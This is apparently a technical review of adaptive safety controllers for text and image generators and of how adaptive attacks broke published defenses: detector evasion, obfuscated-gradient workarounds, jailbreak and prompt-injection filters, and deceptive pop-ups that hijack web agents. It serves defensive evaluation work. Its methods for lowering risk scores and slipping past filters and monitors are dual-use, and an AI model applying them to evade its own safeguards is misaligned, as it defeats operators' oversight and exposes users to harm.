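# Safety controllers as attack surfaces in layered defenses of generative models

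## What a safety controller is and where it sits in a generative system

Companies that offer generative models, which write text or make pictures on request, rarely rely on the model alone to refuse harmful requests. They add software that checks its inputs and outputs. Some of that software does the same thing every time, but a safety controller estimates at run time how risky the current request or partial output is and adjusts the safety intervention to match. This saves computing time and spares ordinary users some needless refusals, but it also makes the level of protection depend on text that an attacker can write.

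### How text and images come out of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In the simple case that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the program picks the most likely token. Each round adds one token, so other software can inspect a partial answer before the rest exists. Each round also produces activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its probabilities.

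Diffusion image generators start from random noise. During training, developers add noise to real images until nothing recognizable remains, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the system runs that network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. It often works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, because this takes less computation. Safety experiments typically use fifty steps. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the picture develops from coarse structure to fine detail, and that an extra term added at each step can steer it without retraining.

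The most common steering term is classifier-free guidance, which is how the user's prompt gets its grip on the picture. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the system combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + g × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The guidance scale g is greater than 1 (*How Diffusion Models Memorize*, 2025), so the formula exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. A safeguard can add a similar term that pushes away from nudity, for example, and can change the term's weight from step to step. Timing matters because the model settles the layout before the fine details, so a later push can change less of the image.

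### Where safeguards act

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards for language models, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the model's run. The same division fits image products. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks each request against policy. A second model then checks all text and images entering the generator, and later checks the finished picture. On a fixed set of prompts written to provoke violations, one of the product's two image models produced a safe picture 77.0% of the time. The checks blocked another 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe picture that the user would have seen.

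All of those checks stand outside the generation process. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual arrangement for image models, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) objects to the equivalent for language models because outside checks don't use the model's activations. Safeguards that do use them need access to the model's internals, which normally only its operator has. A middle course for text is to check an answer while the model is still writing it, and the classifiers built for Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) do this by scoring the answer in batches of tokens.

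### The three parts of a controller

A safety controller has a risk estimator E, a scheduler S and an intervention u that the two of them command. The generator G then runs under that intervention. With x for the user's input and t for the current step:

r = E(x, state)

u = S(r, t)

output = G(x, u)

The "state" is whatever the estimator reads besides the input, such as activations, a partly denoised image or the answer so far. The score r is usually a single number. The scheduler turns it into an action by setting when the intervention starts, how strong it is and when it stops.

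CSTI, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built for image generators in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, is a simple example. Classifier-free guidance already runs the network with and without the prompt, so CSTI subtracts one set of activations from the other and keeps two statistics per channel (the average and the typical magnitude). It does this at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. E computes a risk score from these statistics using a linear formula fitted on examples of the unwanted concept and on harmless prompts. The scheduler decides once, at step 15. The intervention stops generation, which saves the other 35 steps and cuts the time spent on a blocked request by more than 60%. Other controllers intervene more gently or more often. For example, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), or DSC, chooses a correction, its strength and its release at every denoising step.

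The input x appears in both the first and third lines, so the attacker's words determine the risk score and also guide what the generator makes. A controller that reads the internal state instead of the prompt still depends on those words, because the activations and the partial image are computed from them. An attacker therefore looks for an input that keeps r low, or produces a weak or late u, while G still generates the forbidden result. Wang and colleagues state that, for safeguards in general, an attack succeeds only if the safeguard allows the exchange and the output is harmful.

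An attacker's need to fool the estimator can conflict with the need to get a useful answer from the generator, and this conflict is the best reason to think a controller adds real protection. Wording strange enough to fool the estimator may also confuse the generator. Two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried cut a model's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Because the loss varies by disguise, a patient attacker would look for the one that reduces accuracy least.

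### What a controller is not

A fixed filter applies one check at one setting to everything. For instance, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI offers developers five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harm. The developer picks the setting in advance, and the user's request does not change it. The distinction between filters and controllers is not sharp, since a filter is a controller whose scheduler never varies. CSTI, which makes a single decision at a fixed step, is a borderline case. A scheduler that does vary gives attackers a second target, because an input can get the right score and still get the wrong treatment.

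Safety training changes the model's own parameters before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, which was trained to refuse, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model. These refusals continue even if every run-time classifier fails. They are part of the baseline safeguard, the protection that remains when the controller under study adds nothing. An evaluation that leaves out this baseline counts the model's own refusals as the controller's.

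A content policy is a set of written rules about what the system may produce. The estimator approximates those rules and is learned from examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows that the two are separate. The company rewrote the rules, called a constitution, for its biology classifier, then used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. When the classifier fires, the intervention is to hand the request to a less capable model rather than simply refuse it. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and the retrained classifier cut these handovers by about 85%.

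### How a controller can fail

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put Jev, a risk estimator, in front of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and compared two arrangements on 970 prompts. The first was a single gate that blocked any prompt scoring 0.5 or more. The second was tiered, sending prompts below 0.3 straight to the model and blocking those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, which Jev then scored without the prompt.

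The simplest failure is a risk score that is too low. One prompt that the benchmark labels unsafe scored 0.47, and the answer to it scored 0.31, so both arrangements let it through. A controller can also choose the wrong check. Another unsafe prompt scored 0.78, which the single gate would have blocked, but the tiers sent it to answer review, where the answer scored 0.01 and was released to the user. The small model may have written something harmless. The third failure is an intervention that comes at the wrong time or with too little force. This matters most for controllers that act during sampling, and DSC lets through far more unsafe images without the stage that handles timing.

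The remaining two failures, blocked harmless traffic and wasted computation, affect other people. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and its answer scored 0.80, so neither arrangement delivered the answer. The tiers also wasted computation on review, since 43 of the 79 answers they sent there came from harmless prompts. An attacker can cause either failure on purpose, by flooding a service with requests that trigger computationally heavy checks or by planting text that makes other people's requests look dangerous.

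### Error rates and thresholds

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of targets, on which the attacker gets the forbidden result. The two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt on a target independently succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The ASR also depends on who or what judges success. In the DSC evaluation, an image counts as a success when a nudity detector gives it a probability above 0.6. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any answer that contained none of 14 refusal phrases. When one of them read 40 such answers that the unprotected model gave to harmful prompts, six were safe.

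The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a safeguard blocks or alters. For any given estimator, it trades off against missed attacks through the threshold, the score at which the intervention starts. Suppose an estimator gives these invented scores to 1,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks:

| Risk score | Harmless requests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 940 | 6 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 40 | 9 |
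| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.9 and above | 5 | 60 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the system blocks 60 harmless requests (6%) and misses 6 attacks (6%). After users complain, the operator raises the threshold to 0.7, which lowers false positives to 2% but raises missed attacks to 15%. The attack success rate (ASR) may be lower than 15% because the model itself can refuse requests that get past the gate. If it refuses half of them, the ASR is 7.5%. If attackers then reword their requests so that every attack scores 0.2 lower and still works, the gate misses 40% of them. The false positive rate stays at 2%, so the operator can't detect the change from ordinary traffic.

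The measured trade-off looks similar. Without Jev, the small model answered 73.2% of the prompts labeled harmful and refused 1.2% of the safe ones. With a single gate at a threshold of 0.5, 2.4% of the harmful prompts were answered and 10.8% of the safe ones refused. With the tiers, those figures were 5.6% and 4.0%, and 8.1% of all prompts went to the second check. The tiers therefore refused fewer safe prompts but missed more attacks, and Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that their small advantage over a single gate with a better threshold did not hold up consistently on held-out prompts. The safe prompts come from a benchmark designed to look dangerous, so 10.8% overstates the refusal rate ordinary users would see. The results also depend on the choice of harmful prompts. The single gate let through 0.4% of one collection, whose prompts scored 0.98 on average, and 7.5% of another, whose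 prompts averaged 0.87.

Some operators deliberately choose caution in this tradeoff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the company's classifiers for hacking requests. The classifiers also block requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless, so that an evasion that only slightly succeeds gets these requests through and not dangerous ones.

Calibration means setting a threshold to reach a chosen false positive rate, and it needs only harmless examples. Li and colleagues set aside 200 harmless prompts that were not used to fit CSTI. For a new request, they count how many of the 200 score at least as high, add one, and divide by 201. Generation stops if the result is 0.075 or less, which happens when at most 14 of the harmless prompts score at least as high as the request. This rule keeps the expected false positive rate at or below 7.5%, provided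 that future harmless requests resemble the calibration set. This bound does not apply to attacks, which are not drawn at random from a fixed pool. In a separate comparison at a 5% false positive rate, CSTI caught between 92% and 96% of unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. Those prompts came from existing collections, so the figures describe static attacks, which are fixed in advance without regard to the defense.

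### What the attacker can observe

How far an attacker can push the score down depends partly on what comes back after each try. With white-box access, the attacker knows every component and all its parameters and can calculate how a change to the input would change r and u. Black-box access means sending queries, and it comes in two grades. If the scores are visible, each query shows whether the last change helped and by how much. If only final outputs are visible, the attacker learns whether the request went through, and little else. (Wang and colleagues use the same two terms for the defender's access to the model, which is a separate matter.)

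Hiding the scores may not keep attackers from getting them. Jev returns a probability to the developer who calls it, and an application can keep that number private, but an attacker who knows which estimator the application uses may be able to query it directly. Attackers can also learn from a block without seeing a score. When the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to another model. Honest users need that notice to understand why the answer got worse, but attackers also learn from it which side of the threshold their request fell on.

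## What makes an attack adaptive, and what adaptive attacks did to published defenses

CSTI's high detection rates apply to static attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how the defense works. Only the threat model, the stated list of what the attacker may know and change, limits the attack. If the developers then alter the defense, the old attack becomes static and testing starts again.

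In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested 32 published defenses with adaptive attacks, nearly all of them defenses for image classifiers. Most lost almost all the protection their developers had reported. The same happened to defenses for language models in 2025 and for web-browsing agents in 2026.

### Risk as an expected worst case

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category such as "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier misclassifies it. The developer of a defense states how large a change it should withstand. In many of the tests below, no color value may change by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3%.

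The adversarial risk of a classifier f is an average of worst cases:

risk(f) = average over pictures x of [ maximum over allowed changes x′ of loss(f(x′), y) ]

Here y is the correct label, and the loss can simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The same formula applies to a safety controller if x is a forbidden request, the allowed x′ are all the rewordings that keep its meaning, and the loss is 1 when the system complies. The formula averages over requests, but the attacker picks the wording of each one.

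Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so evaluators run an attack and record the worst case it finds. The loss in that case can't exceed the maximum over all allowed cases, so any error in the measured risk is an underestimate. Ordinary test error isn't biased this way, because its errors cancel out over many samples. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes this comparison and calls the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

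Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on 1,000 pictures, and an allowed change to the picture could fool it on 800 of them. A weak attack that finds such a change for only 50 pictures gives a measured risk of 5%, when the true risk is 80%. Testing 10,000 pictures with the same attack would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 5%. Adding a second attack helps if the evaluator counts a picture as a failure when any attack fools the classifier on it, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. If one attack succeeds on 400 pictures and another on a different 400, each alone gives a measured risk of 40%, and combining them gives the true 80%.

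### What the attacker knows

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply this principle to safeguards for language models and assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model assumes, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can send queries. They allow the model's parameters and the random numbers that a defense draws while it runs to remain secret.

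Few parts of a safety controller can be replaced as easily as a leaked key, which an operator can change in minutes. Retraining a risk estimator takes data and time, and the new version may fail on the same inputs as the old one.

### Ten detectors

Early work on adaptive attacks is especially relevant to controllers because it concerns detectors, which do much the same job as a risk estimator. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers, all meant to flag adversarial examples so that the system could reject them. They attacked each detector with up to three levels of knowledge: unaware that it existed, aware of its design and training method but not its parameters, and aware of everything.

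Six of the ten did much worse than their developers believed even against the unaware attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. One detector, which read the classifier's internal activations as several safety controllers do, caught 99% of the examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack it caught 81%, and it had to flag 28% of ordinary pictures to do so.

Carlini and Wagner, with full knowledge of the defense, fooled this detector and the classifier behind it at the same time. The changes to the images had to be 34% larger than without the detector but were still invisible. Hiding the parameters didn't help much. On handwritten digits, an attacker who trained a copy of the detector on different data could evade the original 84% of the time, or 98% with somewhat larger changes.

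One of the other detectors failed even though it relied on a real statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the images' borders, which are almost always black in this dataset and which the usual attacks happened to alter. An attacker could leave the border unchanged. On color photographs, which have no such border, the difference disappeared.

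An attacker who knows the defense can still design a weak attack. The most durable of the ten detectors ran the classifier 30 times, with different neurons randomly switched off each time, and flagged pictures on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of their examples. They traced the failure to their own objective, whose values varied too widely for the search to balance. With a new objective they succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they could have called the detector fairly robust. On color photographs the new attack needed changes about five times larger than usual, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defenses they had not completely broken.

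### Gradients that lead nowhere

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel changes. The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. If the gradient is zero, wrong or random, the search stalls, and the evaluator finds no adversarial example even where many exist. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients "obfuscated gradients" when the defense's design causes them.

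A small invented case shows how a useless gradient can look like robustness. Suppose a risk estimator gives a request the score

r(d) = 0.80 − 0.40 × d

where d measures how far the attacker has changed the request, from 0 to an allowed maximum of 1. The gate blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. At d = 1 the score is 0.40 and the request passes, so an attacker can beat this estimator.

Now the developer rounds the score to one decimal place. The rounded score is 0.8 for every d below 0.125, so the slope at the starting point is zero. A gradient attack has no direction to follow and stays at d = 0. The evaluator records an attack success rate of 0%, even though at d = 1 the rounded score is 0.4 and the request passes.

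An attacker who can see only the scores can take a bigger step. At d = 0.25 the rounded score is 0.7, which gives an average slope of (0.7 − 0.8) / 0.25 = −0.4, and following that slope leads to d = 1. An attacker with white-box access can instead calculate the score with rounding and the slope without it, which also gives −0.4. This is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defense forward but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps.

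Randomized defenses require a different attack because they draw new random numbers on every run, so the gradient from one run fits only that draw. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over many draws to find changes that work on most of them. One defense randomly switched off neurons, and its developers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged over ten draws per step and cut the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Another defense randomly resized and padded each picture. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

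The remaining cause is long chains of computation, which can make the gradient vanish or explode before it reaches the input. An attacker can again use BPDA or rewrite the problem in terms of other variables.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, all accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one partially. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones and four zeros. With adversarial training added, its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves by itself. The developers had trained the classifier against an attack that the encoding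 had already weakened, so the classifier learned less from the training.

The developers' own results contained a warning. Adversarial examples made for a different classifier had cut accuracy to 67%, while their full white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with less knowledge should not do better. Athalye and colleagues list this and four similar signs of a failing gradient search:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many
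- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses
- larger allowed changes do not raise the success rate
- attacks with no limit on the change still fall short of 100%

Many developers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a defense can show none of them and still get its score from obfuscated gradients.

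Two of the nine defenses kept their claimed robustness. Both were forms of adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The better one still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains robust in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, and doesn't protect against kinds of change left out of the training.

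A safety controller for a diffusion generator can easily have all three causes of obfuscated gradients. Its thresholds and on-off decisions have zero slope almost everywhere, generation starts from random noise, and gradients must pass through a long chain of fifty denoising steps. An evaluator learns very little from a failed standard gradient attack on such a controller until someone has dealt with all three causes.

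### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

The criticism changed how researchers tested defenses. In 2019 Carlini and others published guidelines under the title *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defenses whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, most of which had gone through such tests, and found a stronger attack against every one. Four of the results show how the original tests fell short:

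| Defense | Accuracy under attack, as reported | On re-test | Problem in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients that the defense makes useless on purpose |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Unnecessary logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Stopped the attack before it had finished |
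| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the results of failed attacks instead of averaging gradients |

For ensemble diversity, which combines several classifiers trained to disagree, Tramèr and colleagues barely had to adapt the existing attack at first. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of ten lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack from new starting points lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, also repeated, reduced it to 0%. An evaluator who stopped at any earlier stage would have overstated the defense's robustness.

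The developers of the error-correcting codes misread a clear warning in their results. They reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every color value by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform gray that no classifier can label. They took the fall in accuracy to 40% as evidence that their gradients were sound.

Mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it. Adversarial training alone gave the same classifier a score of 42.5% under attack, so mixup inference added only 1.4 points.

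Another of the thirteen was a detector that added noise to a picture and flagged it if the classifier's scores shifted too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the usual attacks produce either barely sufficient or excessively high confidence in the wrong label, and that the detector caught both. They aimed instead for scores that resembled an ordinary picture's, and detection fell to 17%. A more elaborate version combined ten kinds of noise, which required less sensitive thresholds to keep the same false positive rate. It caught only 10%, and their final attack went undetected every time.

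Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody had shown these defenses worked, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. They argue that this kind of testing can't be automated, and no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses. Developers therefore need someone to study each new defense and design an attack for it.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Developers of defenses for language models kept the old testing habits. Nasr and colleagues, a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that most developers tested against fixed lists of old attacks or ran general-purpose attack software without adjusting it. The team considers this worse than how defenses for image classifiers were tested ten years earlier.

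Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses. Some were built against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help for themselves. Others were built against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. Some of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, some train the model to resist attacks, some put a separate filter before or after the model, and some rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. The researchers matched their attacks to each defense, using gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, or human attackers. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

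Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent doing office and travel tasks. These are the results of the automated search for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 80 scenarios:

| Defense | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
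| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard helped the most, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, had no defense, and its attack success rate was 0% on the static attack and 75% on the adaptive search. A developer who had added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and tested it on the static attack could have reported a perfect score.

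Defenses that train the model did no better. MetaSecAlign is a version of the open model Llama 3.3, and its developers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 100% on the original Llama. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on 100% of harmful requests in another benchmark, and StruQ failed in every case tried. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to the same cause as in the image work, which is that training on a fixed set of attacks protects only against that set. For images, only training that continually generated new attacks had given real robustness.

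Of the twelve defenses, the filters are the most similar to the gates in a safety controller. The search received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict after every attempt, so these figures apply to an attacker who can see scores. Many of the texts that got through looked like ordinary office notes. A filter that caught them would also have to block many real notes, and the filters already had more false positives than the other defenses.

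MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless decoy task in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material the agent read as containing an instruction. The defense therefore works only if injected text has the same effect in both runs. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search reached a 76% success rate without any knowledge of the design, because it found, by chance, texts that took effect only in the real run. With full knowledge it reached 95%, so keeping the design secret lowered the success rate by 19 points.

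Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a system is certain to fail because nothing the agent reads can change what it does next. However, the design suits only tasks that the agent can plan in advance.

### People, search programs and unreliable graders

Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human participants, counted as one team, succeeded in all 29.

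The comparison favors the human participants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the automated search ran only once. The search's results also vary a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. A developer who relies only on the automated attack can therefore expect to miss some weaknesses that a skilled person would find, but may miss just as many by hiring two or three testers instead.

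The competition also shows that the attack success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by attempts or by targets. In one challenge, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, a large improvement when counted by attempts. The defense still failed when counted by targets, because at least one submission succeeded.

All these figures depend on deciding correctly what counts as a success, and automatic graders produce both false positives and false negatives. During the reinforcement learning attack on StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score but provided no information about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. In the competition, the automatic check sometimes misjudged a submission, and human judges ruled on appeals. Graders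 can also miss real successes because many are themselves safety classifiers. Wording that gets past the safeguard may also get past the grader, and the evaluator then records the attack as a failure.

### Web agents in November 2026

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Some see only a screenshot, while others also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacker controls a pop-up that looks like a routine notice, such as a request to sign in again. Its button leads to a harmful address that the screenshot doesn't show. An attack succeeds if the agent types into the attacker's sign-in form, grants a permission or requests a file before the defense intervenes.

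Adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 91.87% of the time across ten defenses for the screenshot agent and 91.99% across eleven for the other agent. Without any defense, fixed pop-ups had succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time, respectively.

Adaptation explains less of this than the averages suggest. Most of the defenses had already failed on the fixed pop-ups, with success rates of 87% or more, and adaptive attacks could add only a few points. The large increases came from three defenses:

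| Defense and agent | Fixed pop-ups | Adaptive pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| ICD, screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard's early success resembles the case of the black borders in the digit pictures, because the defense was reacting to how the pages looked rather than to the deception. Nearly all its alarms came from a measure of screenshot complexity, and for one of the agents, the screenshots' uniform borders pushed most pages past the threshold.

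The other defenses failed because they faced a different set of fixed attacks. WARD-2B, a detector that reads the page, stopped every attack on the second agent in an older benchmark, whose pop-ups openly state the harmful instruction. On Zhang and colleagues' fixed pop-ups, which hide the instruction, 87.0% of attacks succeeded, even though nobody had adapted the pop-ups to WARD-2B. A defense can therefore do well on one set of static attacks and fail badly on another.

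Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own pop-ups, and it stopped all of them. But its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other. The perfect score was again measured against fixed attacks, and these attacks were in the detector's training data.

The results for individual defenses warrant caution because the main tests used one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the agent. Zhang and colleagues also used it in place of DeAction's original guard model, and a stronger guard might have done better.

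### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

One can object that these evaluations set a standard no defense could meet, and that real attackers have limited time and money, often can't see the defense's code, and may lose their accounts if they keep trying. Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. They accept defenses that rest on real computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not ones that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. Athalye and colleagues likewise argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

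Most of these attackers had limited resources. In Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defense. Zhang and colleagues allowed ten rounds per page and used the same small open model to write the attacks, with no access to the defenses' parameters. Pop-ups that had worked against one agent also worked on two others more than 80% of the time under every defense. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a private copy of one agent, where nobody is counting failed attempts, and then use it against other agents.

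The reply shows that an attacker can beat a defense, but not how often attackers will. The medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, and the search could make hundreds of attempts without having its account suspended. A defense that raises the median from 58 queries to 110, as MELON did for GPT-5 Mini, could matter a great deal to an operator who closes accounts after 50 blocked requests. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

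A developer can reasonably make that more modest claim, but it needs different evidence: how many attempts an attack takes, what the attacker sees after each one, and what happens to the account. These figures also go out of date. Nasr and colleagues expect that running several searches in parallel would raise their success rates against GPT-5 Mini to the level they reached against the other models.

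## Defenses that compute at test time

Most of the defenses that failed these re-tests treat every input the same way, whereas a safety controller works out a separate response to each one. Its closest precedent is a family of defenses for image classifiers that run an optimization or an auxiliary network on every image at test time. Their developers hoped that adapting to each attack would work better than a fixed defense. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) re-tested nine of these defenses and found that all nine were weaker than reported. Four of them made the classifier slightly weaker than it was without them.

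### Changing the picture or changing the network

Input purification alters the picture before the classifier receives it. Model adaptation leaves the picture unchanged and adjusts the classifier's parameters or activations for that one picture. Both usually solve a small optimization problem for each input, computing a number that should be low for ordinary pictures and taking a few steps to reduce it. The number serves as the risk estimator, and the resulting change to the picture or classifier is the intervention. A controller that corrects a language model's activations during generation is a form of model adaptation.

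Croce and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access to everything except the random numbers that some defenses draw. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten categories. In all but one case, the attacker could change each color value by up to 8/255. The table shows accuracy under attack. The "classifier alone" column corresponds to the baseline safeguard, and running time is relative to that classifier.

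| Defense | Alters | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | network | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD | picture | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | picture | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| SOAP | picture | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | picture | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
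| AID-purifier | picture | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Natural supervision | picture | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Score-based purification | picture | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The closed-loop row is the exception, with changes of up to 2/255. The defense's developers reported 50%, but Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% when they rebuilt it and repeated the original attack.

Five of the nine defenses protected a classifier that was already robust, and none of the five improved it. SODEF, HD and natural supervision lowered its accuracy by only one or two points, which could partly be chance, and HD left two other classifiers practically unchanged. AID-purifier lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. A better attack could lower any of these accuracies, so the comparison assumes that the attack on the classifier alone was close to the best possible.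 This assumption is plausible because researchers had spent years attacking adversarially trained classifiers with good standard software.

The other four defenses protected classifiers with little or no robustness of their own. Three of them added less than six points of accuracy. One of these, SOAP, added 3.7 points, even though it tries eleven purification strengths on every picture and runs five optimization steps for each. Score-based purification gave the only clear gain, but it reached about half the accuracy of the strongest classifier in the table.

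Some of the inflated figures arose because AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, returns the original image when its attack fails. SODEF's developers ran it on the robust classifier alone and then tested the defended classifier on the results, so most of the images they used were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test, the defended classifier scored 60.9%, but its score fell to 52.2% when they used the failed attempts instead of the original images.

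### Does an attacker have to silence the controller?

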